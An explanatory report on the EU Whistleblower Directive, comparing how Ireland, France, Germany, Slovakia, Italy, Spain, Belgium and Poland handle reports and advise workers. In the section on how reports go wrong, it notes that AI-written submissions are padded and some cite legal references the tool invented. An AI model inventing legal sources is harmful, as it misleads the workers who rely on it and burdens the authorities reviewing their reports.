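# National whistleblower authorities in the EU after the 2019 Directive, and how they could handle disclosures about general-purpose AI

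## What the 2019 Directive requires of member states

Whistleblower protection law concerns people who learn through their work that an organisation is breaking the rules and who report it at some risk to their livelihood. Its common basis across Europe is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. Each member state must pass its own law to achieve the result the Directive requires, a step called transposition. The Directive sets minimum standards, so states may give more protection than it requires, but they may not use it as a reason to cut existing protection.

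Only eight member states had a comprehensive whistleblower law before the Directive, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). In a 2017 survey, 81% of the people who had experienced or witnessed corruption had not reported it, mostly for fear of retaliation. The survey is cited in *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and civil society groups.

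Under Article 1, the Directive's purpose is to improve the enforcement of Union law, and protecting individuals is the means to that end. The Directive therefore covers breaches of EU rules in ten listed areas (among them public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, public health and data protection), as well as fraud against the EU budget and breaches of internal market rules. It leaves out purely national wrongdoing, though a large majority of states have extended their own laws beyond the list. New EU acts can be brought within the Directive's scope, as Article 87 does for the EU's 2024 AI Act.

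### Who counts as a reporter

A reporter ("reporting person" in the legal text) is someone who acquires information on breaches through their work and reports or publicly discloses it. Article 4 covers employees and civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It does not cover ordinary members of the public because, according to the recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles), they do not depend on the organisation for a living and so do not face work-related retaliation. The Directive also protects people who help a reporter in confidence, and colleagues or relatives whom an employer might punish instead, even if they report nothing themselves.

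The information can be a reasonable suspicion rather than proof, but not rumour or hearsay. It can also concern a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, an attempt to conceal a breach, or conduct that follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

Article 6 then protects reporters only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. An inspector who reports a safety certificate as forged keeps the protection even if the certificate turns out to be genuine, provided the suspicion was reasonable given what the inspector knew at the time. The same applies if the inspector reasonably but wrongly believed that EU law governed the certificate. The reporter's motive is irrelevant. Someone who knowingly reports false information loses protection, and member states must provide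 penalties for doing so.

National laws have not always kept to this test. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), a review of the transposing laws as written, found a few that appear to take motive into account. Some of the authorities that handle reports would like a stricter rule. In an annex to a submission to the Commission, their network, the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA, 2026), passed on a proposal to protect only reports that the recipient finds sufficiently substantiated. The same annex contains the opposite request, that the Commission confirm Article 6 as the complete list of conditions. The second seems to fit the Directive's aim better, because under the first a worker would have to report before learning whether the law protected the report.

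### Three routes

Internal reporting means reporting within the organisation. Every private employer with 50 or more workers must have a channel for it, and so must public bodies, though states may exempt small ones. External reporting means reporting to a competent authority, a public body that the state has named to receive reports and follow them up. Public disclosure means making the information public, for instance through the press or social media.

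Article 10 expressly allows a reporter to go straight to an authority without reporting internally first. States must encourage people to try the internal channel first, but only where the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Several states nevertheless passed laws that required internal reporting first or allowed direct external reports only in special circumstances, which the European Commission counts as incorrect transposition. A worker in such a state who relies on the Directive's text and reports directly to an authority could find that national law offers no protection.

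Article 15 sets stricter conditions for protecting people who go public. They are protected if they have already reported externally, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action followed within the time limits. They are also protected if they go public at once because they reasonably believe that the breach puts the public in imminent or obvious danger, that an external report would bring retaliation, or that an external report is unlikely to succeed, for example because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

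### What a competent authority must do

Under Article 11, the authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter has asked it not to or the acknowledgement could expose the reporter's identity. It must follow up diligently, and it must give the reporter feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. It must also communicate the final outcome of any investigation, but the Directive sets no deadline for this.

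A person who files a report on 1 March should hear by 8 March that it has arrived, and by about the start of June what the authority is doing about it. "Feedback" means information on the action "envisaged or taken" and the grounds for it, so a letter explaining that the authority has closed the file or passed it to another body would qualify. "Follow-up" covers anything the recipient does to check the allegations and, where relevant, address the breach, from an internal enquiry to prosecution to closure. The NEIWA annex includes complaints that virtually any procedure after receipt counts as follow-up, and that the Directive offers little guidance on how to run an investigation. An authority can therefore meet the time limits without investigating the report thoroughly.

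The one real consequence of the deadlines is that a whistleblower may go public and keep the Directive's protection if the three or six months pass without appropriate action.

Member states may allow authorities to close cases that are clearly minor or that repeat an earlier report without adding anything new, and to deal with reports of serious breaches first when they receive a large number of reports. An authority that closes a case on either ground must give its reasons to the person who made the report, who can challenge the decision in court.

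Many reports will go to the wrong authority, because workers can't be expected to know which national regulator enforces which rule. Article 11(6) requires an authority that receives a report but lacks the competence to address the breach to send the report to the competent authority, securely and within a reasonable time, and to tell the person who made it without delay. It sets no specific deadline for the transfer. According to the European Commission, about half of the member states transposed this provision incorrectly. Some placed the duty only on certain authorities, while others left out the requirement to transfer the report securely or to notify the person who made it.

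The duty in Article 11(6) covers only forwarding within a country, because the Directive defines a competent authority as a *national* authority. A separate clause governs transmission to EU bodies, and it applies only "where provided for under Union or national law". National regulators enforce the rules on most subjects, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The limit therefore matters much more for reports about these models. A worker may also report directly to an EU body, and Article 6(4) then gives the same protection as for an external report.

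### Confidentiality, retaliation and support

Article 16 prohibits disclosing a whistleblower's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The same rule covers any detail from which others could deduce the identity, which in a small team may be most of the report. Disclosure without consent is allowed only where the law requires it in an investigation or court case and the requirement is necessary and proportionate, for instance to safeguard the rights of the accused. The authority must first inform the whistleblower and explain its reasons in writing, unless doing so would jeopardise the investigation or case. Each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous whistleblower who is later identified has the same protection as any other.

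Retaliation is any act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment to the reporter. Article 19 obliges states to prohibit it in every form, including threats and attempts. Its open-ended list of fifteen examples includes dismissal, demotion, bad references, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referral. Article 21 also protects reporters from legal claims. Reporters who break a confidentiality agreement are not liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection does not cover someone who obtained the information through a self-standing criminal offence such as hacking. Article 24 prevents employers from contracting out of any of these rights.

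Article 21(5) shifts the burden of proof, because a ban on retaliation is of little use if the reporter has to prove the employer's motive. The reporter has to establish that he or she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the report caused the detriment, unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

The phrase "duly justified grounds" in Article 21(5) is a weak spot. Recital 93 sets a demanding standard, under which the employer should have to show that the measure was "not linked in any way" to the report. But the article can be read more loosely, so that any respectable reason is enough, and Nowers and Terracol warn that an employer could simply create one. Several national laws are weaker still. The European Commission found that some require the reporter to make an initial case that the measure was retaliation, which the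 presumption was meant to spare them, and that one drops the presumption after two years.

A dismissed worker may run out of money long before a court rules. Article 21(6) therefore requires access to interim relief, such as a temporary order suspending the dismissal while the case continues. But it requires this only "in accordance with national law" and does not specify who grants the order or how fast. NEIWA describes the lack of effective preventive or interim measures as a major gap. It also reports that many competent authorities cannot fine employers who retaliate, even though Article 23 requires states to have dissuasive penalties for retaliation.

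Article 20 lists the support that states must make available:

- free, independent and comprehensive information and advice on procedures, remedies and protection against retaliation;
- effective assistance from competent authorities before any other authority involved in protecting the reporter, which may include certification, a formal statement that the person qualifies for protection;
- legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, and in other proceedings where national law provides it.

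Financial and psychological support are optional, as is certification, which exists only where national law creates it. Under recital 90, the courts decide whether someone meets the conditions for protection, even if that person has a certificate.

### Functions without a fixed institution

The Directive specifies very little about which bodies should carry out nearly all of the duties described above. Recital 64 lists courts, sector regulators, law enforcement agencies, anti-corruption bodies and ombudsmen as possible recipients of reports, and recital 65 allows an authority either to investigate a report itself or to refer it elsewhere. Article 20(3) allows but does not require support to come from an information centre or "a single and clearly identified independent administrative authority". A state can comply whether it assigns advice, intake, routing, investigation and protection to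 one body or to dozens, which is why the national authorities differ so much.

Article 11 requires independent and autonomous reporting channels. Under Article 12, a channel meets this requirement if it keeps information complete and confidential, prevents unauthorised staff from accessing it, and stores it durably. The test does not cover how a government appoints or removes the head of the authority, or who controls the authority's budget.

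One argument for this restraint was that many sectors already had regulators with working channels and the expertise to judge a report, so a compulsory new body would have duplicated them. But Nowers and Terracol stress that it has left much of the EU with a fragmented set of authorities, unclear mandates and limited accountability. NEIWA wants the Directive amended to oblige states to designate independent supervisory authorities with powers to investigate and enforce.

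### Late laws, fines and an unfinished evaluation

States had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive. Malta, Portugal and Sweden managed it. Eight more states notified complete laws in 2022 and thirteen in 2023, by the European Commission's count. The Commission had opened proceedings against the other 24 in January 2022, and in March 2023 it took six of them to the Court of Justice. The judgment against Poland came in April 2024. The remaining five followed on 6 March 2025, and the Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) lists the penalties:

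| Member state | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34,000,000 |
| Czech Republic | €2,300,000 |
| Hungary | €1,750,000 |
| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 for each further day without a law |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

Germany had attributed its delay to its 2021 elections and to proceedings in the parliamentary conciliation committee. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*, the Court replied that domestic circumstances do not excuse a missed deadline. The fines were only for lateness. All 27 member states now have a law, but the Commission can still bring proceedings over faulty content, and its 2024 review found many faults.

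The Commission has not yet reported on the impact of the national laws, though Article 27 required it to do so by 17 December 2025. In 2024, citing the delays, it promised the report by 2026 at the latest. It opened a call for evidence in August 2025, which drew 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers, and ran a public questionnaire from January to April 2026. Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway* gave the last quarter of 2026 as the completion date. When the Commission's expert group of member states met in Brussels on 27 November 2026, only preliminary findings of the supporting study were on the agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

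The evidence for that evaluation is likely to be patchy. States must send the Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and money recovered, but only "if they are available at a central level", and NEIWA considers the figures often incomplete and not comparable. The authorities in NEIWA want the evaluation to lead to stronger legislation. Nowers and Terracol would rather enforce the existing text than revise it, because they expect business groups to use any revision to raise the threshold for internal channels from 50 workers to 250.

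## Choosing the body: how member states divided the tasks

Because the Directive did not specify which institutions should do the work, each parliament first had to decide whether to create a new office or give the tasks to an existing one. A new office can employ staff who work only on these tasks, as the Dutch House for Whistleblowers has done since 2016, but it starts with no reputation and few allies. An existing body can start sooner and costs less, but it brings the limits of its old mandate, which mattered a great deal in France.

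Parliaments also had to choose between one recipient for reports and many. A nuclear safety regulator can judge a report about a reactor far better than a general whistleblowing office, but a worker will find a single office more easily than the right one among forty. Most of the states described here have a central body alongside specialised regulators. They differ mainly in what the central body may do: pass reports on, check them first, restrain an employer, or impose fines.

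### Ombudsmen who pass reports on

Ireland has had a general whistleblower law since July 2014, but it had no central office for reports until the Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022 took effect on 1 January 2023. That Act created the post of Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and Ger Deering, who was already the national Ombudsman, has held it from the start. The President appoints the Ombudsman, who is independent, on the recommendation of both houses of parliament.

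The Commissioner's main job is to find the right recipient for each report. According to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025*, the office must first look for a prescribed person, usually a regulator that the minister has named for the field. If there is none, it looks for an "other suitable person", such as the national health service, which is not on the minister's list but often receives reports about healthcare. The Commissioner may accept a report and follow it up only if both searches fail, and has no say in how another recipient handles a report once that recipient has accepted it. Transparency International Ireland, a non-governmental organisation, runs the helpline, the legal advice centre and the psychological support service, and the Workplace Relations Commission and the courts rule on penalisation.

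The office dealt with 283 reports in 2023, 262 in 2024 and 411 in 2025. Deering does not think the 57% jump in 2025 means that workers are reporting much more wrongdoing, because many of the reports are grievances or personal disputes. The office also noticed more very long submissions written with AI.

This arrangement is weakest when no regulator covers the subject of a report. The Commissioner received several reports about the finances and governance of sports clubs, social clubs and voluntary bodies, and in some cases could find nobody to send them to. He accepted those himself, but he has no power to enforce rules or impose sanctions, and he expects the results to be limited. He found a similar gap for trade union governance problems that aren't crimes.

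Poland also chose its ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, whom the lower house of parliament elects for five years with the consent of the upper house. The external channel opened on 25 December 2024 under the Act of 14 June 2024, which parliament passed two months after the Court of Justice ruled against Poland for missing the Directive's deadline. The Commissioner makes a preliminary check of each report and passes it to the public body responsible for the subject. Workers can also report directly to that body. Retaliation is a criminal offence, so the courts decide on punishment.

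Belgium split the central role between two institutions, through a law of 28 November 2022 for the private sector and another of 8 December 2022 for federal public bodies. The Federal Ombudsman, appointed by the House of Representatives, coordinates external reports and sends them to the competent sector authorities. It also investigates reports about the federal administration and runs an out-of-court procedure for people who suffer retaliation. The Federal Institute for the Protection and Promotion of Human Rights gives advice and legal and psychological support.

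This split lets an adviser who will never have to rule on the report tell a worker frankly that the case is weak, and it lets the worker speak freely without starting a procedure. But one worker may have to deal with the institute, the ombudsman and a regulator over the same matter, and Belgium's regions and communities have their own arrangements for their public services.

### Why France chose the Défenseur des droits

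France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits ("defender of rights"), had been working with whistleblowers for three years when the EU adopted the Directive. In February 2016, a study by the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and the country's highest administrative court, found the scattered rules for particular sectors so uneven that people could not tell whether they were protected, according to the Défenseur des droits' *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2024). In December 2016, Parliament replaced those rules with a general status for whistleblowers in an anti-corruption law known as Sapin II. A companion organic law, the type of law that governs constitutional bodies, required the Défenseur to direct whistleblowers to the right authority and watch over their rights.

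This choice followed the Conseil d'État's advice. It also meant France did not have to create a new independent authority, as Bernalicis (2020) points out in *La protection effective des lanceuses et des lanceurs d’alerte*, or leave protection to each sector's regulators. But parliament did not give the Défenseur enough staff for the task. The institution received between 61 and 84 complaints a year from 2017 to 2020 and had one full-time post to handle them, while the Dutch body had about twenty people.

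Parliament had also wanted the Défenseur to give whistleblowers financial help, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck out this provision in December 2016. The Council held that the Défenseur's role under Article 71-1 of the constitution, ensuring respect for rights and freedoms, did not include providing financial help.

**The inspectorate proposed in 2020.** Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy of the left-wing opposition party La France insoumise, reopened the question in March 2020 with two bills to transpose the Directive. He considered a new whistleblowing authority but instead proposed attaching a "general inspectorate" to the Défenseur. The inspectorate would receive and assess external reports, support the people who made them and audit employers' internal channels. He also sought, through an amendment, to give it the power to demand documents.

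The inspectorate was to work through seven specialised commissions, for fields such as nuclear safety, personal data and financial crime. Bernalicis argued that no single office could handle reports on every subject. The commissions would draw on officials, academics and people nominated by associations, and they could help a whistleblower strengthen a case or find out early that the alarm was false. His design would have combined intake, expertise and support in one body, which no later French text proposed.

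The law committee of the National Assembly rejected the proposal. Raphaël Gauvain, speaking for the governing party, said that parliament should first evaluate Sapin II, the 2016 law. Sylvain Waserman, a centrist deputy who had written a report on whistleblowers for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, objected that the inspectorate should not set its own criteria for who counts as a whistleblower. Bernalicis replied that Sapin II already set those criteria and that the courts would make the final decision. Waserman also thought that the few weeks before the plenary debate were too short to redesign the system.

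Whistleblowers often learn only after years of litigation that the law protected them. Waserman raised another option, an independent authority to deal with this problem, and called it an interesting avenue, but the committee did not pursue it. I would not say the deputies refuted the case for the inspectorate, since most of their objections concerned timing and consultation.

 The pandemic then kept the remaining bill off the plenary agenda.

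Waserman returned in 2021 with two bills of his own, which left existing regulators to investigate reports and strengthened the Défenseur's central role. In the first version, the Défenseur could issue a binding decision assigning a report to an authority when no authority, or more than one, was competent. It could then use its own powers to make sure that the authority dealt with the report. The Conseil d'État warned on 4 November 2021 that this went beyond Article 71-1 and might be unconstitutional. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des lanceurs d’alerte* (Waserman, 2021) records that the committee removed both powers six days later.

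Waserman argued that the Défenseur's standing would be enough to make the authorities answer. As a partial replacement, the committee allowed the Défenseur to direct a whistleblower to a body outside the official list if that body was best placed to handle the matter. It also made certification an opinion, which does not bind a judge.

The Conseil d'État considered it unconstitutional to make the Défenseur provide psychological and financial support, so the committee instead allowed the external authorities to provide it. Cécile Untermaier, a Socialist deputy, pointed out that those authorities had no funds for it.

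Both texts became law on 21 March 2022. They cover every subject and also protect people who report something they learned outside work. A decree of 3 October 2022 lists more than forty external authorities (AERS). The President of the Republic appoints the Défenseur for a single six-year term. The reform added a deputy for whistleblowers and a dedicated service.

France therefore has a coordinator with constitutional rank that cannot give the other authorities orders. That was a defensible compromise in 2021, when the Défenseur received few complaints and the regulators already had the expertise. But complaints from whistleblowers passed 900 in 2025, after growing by more than 70% a year, according to the Défenseur des droits' *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026). The external authorities are also going through a "crisis of growth", and the government has not changed the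 regulatory framework, despite the recommendations in the Défenseur's first report.

### Germany's central intake office

Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act, which took effect on 2 July 2023, placed a federal reporting office, the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, inside the Federal Office of Justice, an agency under the justice ministry. The reporting office works independently of the agency's other tasks. The financial regulator BaFin and the federal cartel office run channels for their own fields, so a worker has three main federal offices to choose from.

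The office's staff first check whether the person learned of the matter through work, whether the law covers the alleged breach, whether an exception applies, and whether the report contains enough to investigate. They may then contact the employer, or hand the case to a prosecutor or a regulator, usually without identifying details at first. After handing over a case, they keep the file open until the other body has finished, relay its questions to the whistleblower and, where secrecy rules allow, pass on the result. In Ireland, nobody does this for the whistleblower, because the Commissioner's role ends once the report has been transmitted.

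Demand has grown quickly. The Externe Meldestelle des Bundes' *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) records 410 reports in the second half of 2023, 1,802 in 2024 and over 1,400 in the first half of 2025. Requests for advice rose from 814 in all of 2024 to more than 1,000 in the first half of 2025.

The outcomes for 2024 are much smaller numbers:

| Outcome in 2024 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Internal investigation at the employer or public body | 23 |
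| Handed to a prosecutor | 71 |
| Handed to another authority | 143 |

These add up to 237, or about 13 for every 100 reports received that year. The ratio is rough, since some of the cases may date from 2023 and the office sometimes sends one report to several bodies. Prosecutors told the office they had opened investigations in 33 cases, and it heard of no court proceedings. After some referrals, authorities responsible for workplace safety, the environment, fire safety and food hygiene inspected sites and stopped breaches they found.

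Part of the gap probably comes from reports that the law does not cover, such as complaints about court judgments or private disputes. Another part comes from anonymity. Since July 2024 the office has had an online channel for exchanging messages with anonymous reporters, and over 90% of reports now arrive that way. Some of these people never log in again, so the office can't ask them which details might identify them. Its duty of confidentiality then often prevents it from passing the report on, and the report may never be investigated.

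The main limit of the German arrangement is that the office can explain a whistleblower's rights, but only the courts can stop a dismissal. The office sits under a ministry, which is less of a legal problem than it may seem because the Directive's test of independence is narrow.

### Authorities with power over employers

Slovakia, Italy and Spain went further and gave a central authority the power to punish employers. Slovakia's parliament passed Act 54/2019 in January 2019, months before the EU adopted the Directive, and the Whistleblower Protection Office opened in September 2021. Parliament elects the office's head for a seven-year term, and the first was Zuzana Dlugošová. Prosecutors and administrative authorities investigate the reported wrongdoing, while the office deals mainly with employers. An employer needs the office's consent before acting against a protected whistleblower, and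 the office can also impose fines.

Italy chose its existing anti-corruption authority, ANAC, which also supervises public procurement. ANAC's president and four other council members serve for six years, and their appointment needs a two-thirds majority in the relevant parliamentary committees. Legislative Decree 24 of 10 March 2023 made ANAC the recipient of external reports for both the public and the private sector. ANAC can fine those responsible between €10,000 and €50,000 for retaliation, obstructing a report, breaching confidentiality or failing to set up an internal channel. The courts decide whether to reinstate a dismissed worker.

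The obvious criticism of the Italian law is that a worker may report to ANAC only under certain conditions, for instance if the internal channel is missing or has not responded, or if the worker has good reason to fear retaliation. The Directive sets no such conditions. Although the Italian law provides for real sanctions, some workers will not be sure whether they may report to ANAC.

Spain created a new body, the Independent Authority for the Protection of Informants, through Law 2/2023 of 20 February 2023. The government appoints the authority's president for five years on the justice minister's proposal, with a vote in a parliamentary committee. The authority can receive and examine reports, support the people who make them and impose fines of up to €1 million on organisations. Several regions have their own authorities, including Catalonia's anti-fraud office. The national authority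 began work only on 1 September 2025, under its first president, Manuel Villoria, so workers could not contact it for two and a half years after the law was passed. Among the eight countries, this is the clearest example of the delay that creating a new body can cause.

### Who does what

The table shows the main division of tasks at national level. "Protects" means ruling on retaliation or stopping it. Police and prosecutors can investigate crimes in all eight countries, so the table names them only where a country's arrangement relies heavily on them.

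| Country | Advises | Receives | Routes | Investigates | Protects | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Transparency International Ireland | Prescribed persons; Commissioner | Commissioner | Recipient of the report; Commissioner as last resort | Workplace Relations Commission; courts | Courts |
| Slovakia | Whistleblower Protection Office | The office; prosecutors; administrative authorities | The office | Prosecutors; administrative authorities | The office; courts | The office |
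| France | Défenseur des droits | External authorities, including the Défenseur in its own fields | Défenseur des droits | External authorities | Courts, with the Défenseur's support | Courts |
| Germany | Federal reporting office | Federal reporting office; BaFin; cartel office | Federal reporting office | Prosecutors; regulators | Courts | Other administrative authorities |
| Italy | Associations under agreement with ANAC | ANAC | ANAC | ANAC in its field; other authorities | Courts, with ANAC establishing retaliation | ANAC |
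| Spain | Independent authority | Independent authority; regional authorities | Independent authority | Independent authority; other competent bodies | Independent authority through support measures; courts | Independent authority; regional authorities |
| Belgium | Federal human rights institute | Federal Ombudsman; sector authorities | Federal Ombudsman | Sector authorities; Ombudsman for federal bodies | Federal Ombudsman out of court; courts | Courts |
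| Poland | Commissioner for Human Rights | Commissioner; public bodies | Commissioner | Competent public bodies | Courts | Courts |

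## Advising a worker before a report is made

Article 20 of the Directive entitles workers to free and independent advice. They need it most before they report, because a worker who sends a signed report to the wrong people can't become anonymous again, and one who goes public too early may lose protection. An adviser has to settle whether the matter is wrongdoing or a personal grievance, who should receive the report, what evidence the worker may keep, and how far the law protects the worker if the employer retaliates.

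### Wrongdoing or grievance

Many people who look for help want redress for something that happened to them personally. Transparency International (TI) Ireland's helpline took 1,432 calls between 2020 and 2024, according to Ó Giobúin's *Speak Up Report 2025* (2025). Whistleblowers made 39.5% of the calls, people the helpline classed as victims made 38%, and witnesses made 17%.

It can be hard to tell a whistleblowing report from a personal grievance. In France, the Défenseur des droits recognises people as whistleblowers only if they act in the general interest, and most of its refusals concern people who reported harm to themselves alone. It recognised an employee who reported a colleague's sexual misconduct, because her report mentioned other victims and she wanted to protect all the women in the company. It refused an official who complained of a breach of medical confidentiality in their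 own file and only assumed that colleagues had suffered the same. French workers who suffer harassment or discrimination have equivalent protection against retaliation, so for them the distinction mainly affects where they can take their complaint, because the external authorities do not handle reports that concern only the person making them.

The Défenseur also refused an employee who had threatened to report unless the employer offered a larger settlement, and who reported only when the talks failed. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the Directive, under which motive is irrelevant. Still, an adviser should tell a worker never to use a report to bargain with an employer, because the worker would have to convince a court that motive is irrelevant.

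### Channel, evidence and protection

The choice of channel affects how many people learn the reporter's name. A French prosecutor has the strongest powers to investigate a crime, but the accused may gain access to the case file, including the reporter's identity. The Défenseur des droits explains this risk to everyone it directs to a prosecutor. A worker who chooses the wrong channel can also lose protection. The Défenseur refused to recognise one official as a whistleblower after the official posted a comment about a crime on an intranet that many colleagues could read, without first reporting it internally or to an outside authority.

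French criminal law now exempts whistleblowers from liability for theft or for handling stolen material in connection with a report. Medical secrecy remains outside the scope of whistleblowing, so a nurse or doctor has to report without breaching it. Workers who go looking for proof take a larger risk. One employer punished an official who made enquiries before reporting and didn't tell superiors about them. The Défenseur considers the punishment excessive, but the courts have not yet ruled. It is safer for workers to keep documents they can already access through their job and leave the investigation to the authority.

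Too little evidence is also a problem. The Défenseur has turned down people who made accusations against named individuals with nothing to support them.

Legal protection is often what workers misunderstand most. In Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission or a court decides whether the employer broke the law only after the employer has acted, and the worker has to bring the claim within a time limit, but the country's Protected Disclosures Commissioner says workers tend to believe that the law shields them from the moment they report. French law also helps a whistleblower win in court but does not prevent retaliation, according to Cleo Bour, legal manager of the French support association Maison des lanceurs d'alerte, in a 2026 article carried by Modern Ghana.

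Anonymity won't always prevent it either, because the facts may point to one person. France's national order of veterinary surgeons, which oversees a profession of about 22,000, finds it extremely difficult to hide the identity of vets who report their own employers. It tells them so and asks whether they want to go on.

### How reports go wrong

The Protected Disclosures Commissioner's annual report for 2025 is the best available account of what happens when workers report without good advice. Many of the reports it covers were really grievances or complaints about a public service. On 20 occasions, ministers' offices forwarded letters from people who had not meant to make a disclosure. The recipient of a misfiled grievance will probably close it after an initial assessment, and by then the time limit for an employment claim may have run out.

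Many of these reports also went to ministers, state agencies, the police and the media at the same time, which the Commissioner considers neither appropriate nor helpful. Each extra copy gives more people the whistleblower's name, and a copy to a journalist may count as public disclosure, which the Directive protects only under stricter conditions. Three people submitted 66 of the 411 reports in 2025, so the total overstates how many workers came forward.

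The Commissioner cannot judge a reporter's case, supervise the body that received it, or hear an appeal when that body does too little, though some reporters expect him to. Any right to "fair procedures" belongs to the person accused, but some reporters ask for it themselves because they regard the investigation as their own. The reporter is owed confidentiality, follow-up and feedback, and the feedback may be very brief. An adviser could correct these expectations in one conversation, which would probably spare the worker a good deal of bitterness later.

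Anonymous reports more than doubled, from 35 in 2024 to 76. Three people who raised similar concerns about one private employer used temporary email addresses, and the office's acknowledgements bounced. An anonymous report can still be useful if it is clear and specific, but the office cannot ask follow-up questions if it has no way to reach the person who made it. People who want to report anonymously should use an address they can keep checking.

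The newest problem is reports written with AI tools. The Commissioner finds them longer and padded with general information that has little to do with the wrongdoing. Some contain legal references that the tool invented. His staff have to find the real concern and choose a recipient, normally within 14 days. They extended that period for 72 reports in 2025, though the Christmas break accounts for some of the extensions and the Commissioner does not count how many reports involved AI. He does not object to the tools, but he advises people to write something short in their own words, and to check every statement if an AI tool has helped.

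Some workers probably turn to AI because they think a report has to read like a legal brief and they have no lawyer. The Commissioner stresses that a report does not have to be written that way.

French authorities have similar trouble. The country's anti-corruption agency received 2,257 reports in 2025, and its director told the Défenseur des droits that only 11% were usable or within its remit. The agency is now building an online form that guides people before they submit a report.

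### Who gives the advice

In Ireland, workers can phone, email or visit the Protected Disclosures Commissioner before they report. In one case, a caller did not want to describe a serious matter by phone or email, so staff arranged a meeting. At the meeting, staff explained the Commissioner's role, what would happen next, the support available from TI Ireland and where to go about penalisation. The caller decided to report that same day, and staff sent the caller their notes to correct.

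The case also shows how little the office can advise on substance. The Commissioner does not assess whether a report describes wrongdoing, or even whether the person making it is legally a worker. Much of the caller's report concerned a line manager, health accommodations and pay, and it went to the head of their former organisation. An adviser free to assess the case might have suggested an employment claim instead.

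In Ireland, a worker considering a report can get advice from Transparency International (TI) Ireland, which the government has designated to support whistleblowers. Its helpline has helped more than 3,100 people since it opened in 2011. Trained staff and volunteers run it, and people can reach them through a freephone number, the messaging app Signal or a secure form. Most get basic information about channels and remedies. The helpline refers about one in ten to a legal adviser, increasingly at its own Transparency Legal Advice Centre, which has given free advice since 2016. Legal privilege covers what the centre's clients discuss with their solicitor.

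The centre is small, with two solicitors at the end of 2024. It had taken on 161 cases by then, and during 2024 it offered 45 appointments and took on 23 clients. Ó Giobúin acknowledges that there are sometimes waiting lists. The centre does not represent clients in court because it wants to advise as many people as possible.

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office does most of the advising itself. Its lawyers answer a free hotline, and its page *I want to make a report* invites people to call even if they are unsure whether they have seen anything illegal. The office advises them on which evidence to submit and helps them file a criminal or administrative complaint. It can also forward the report under its own name. According to the office's *Summary information for the whistleblower*, a lawyer asks for the worker's consent before forwarding a report, removes identifying details if the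 worker wants that, and passes on the result if the investigating authority supplies one.

Demand rose sharply in 2025. The Whistleblower Protection Office's *Whistleblowing and Society 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and retaliation complaints received | 180 | 335 |
| Proceedings, including help with reports and retaliation | 186 | 277 |

In 2025, 554 people contacted the office, and it received 335 submissions. This suggests that a couple of hundred people got in touch without filing anything, though the estimate is rough because one person can file several times.

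In France, anyone may ask the Défenseur des droits which authority should receive a report. The Défenseur can also certify that a person who has already reported is a whistleblower.

Associations do much of the hands-on work, such as helping workers draft a report. The Maison des lanceurs d'alerte, which gets the most attention, offers legal and psychological support. Seventeen associations and trade unions founded it in October 2018. A compliance manager at a multinational told the Défenseur how the Maison and Transparency International had helped him write a report about bribery for the national financial prosecutor. He had thousands of cross-checked documents, and the prosecutor opened an investigation that ended in a settlement with the company.

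Few workers get help of this kind. The Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte had supported just over 400 whistleblowers between its founding and April 2025, according to its *Médiatiser une alerte*. The Défenseur des droits received more than twice as many complaints in 2025 alone. French law protects non-profit organisations that help a whistleblower. The Défenseur interprets this protection as covering associations and unions, but no court has yet defined its limits.

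### Money and psychological help

A worker deciding whether to report also needs to know how they would support themselves if reporting went badly. The Défenseur des droits describes a hospital doctor who reported a colleague's disputed medical practice and then had to challenge nine measures against him, from suspension to removal from his post. Eight years later, he had been through 22 sets of proceedings and estimated his legal fees at €140,000.

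The 2022 reform allowed France's 41 external authorities to provide financial and psychological support, but none has the means to do so, as Cécile Untermaier had warned. The Défenseur now doubts that they are the right bodies to provide it. Their job is to find out whether a report is true, but a worker who reported in good faith may need help even after the authority has closed the case as unfounded.

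The Défenseur's first report therefore asked for a dedicated support fund and for legal aid without a means test. The government has provided neither, and the Défenseur repeated the request in 2026. It also made a more modest request, asking the government to examine whether whistleblowers forced to resign by retaliation could receive unemployment benefit. Treating retaliation as a legitimate reason for resigning would open an existing scheme to them, which looks easier than creating a new fund. But it would not help workers who stay in their jobs and face years of legal bills.

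French judges can order the other side to pay a whistleblower's costs in advance. An employment tribunal first used this power in 2025, awarding €16,000. That amount helps in a single case, but it is only about a ninth of what the doctor spent.

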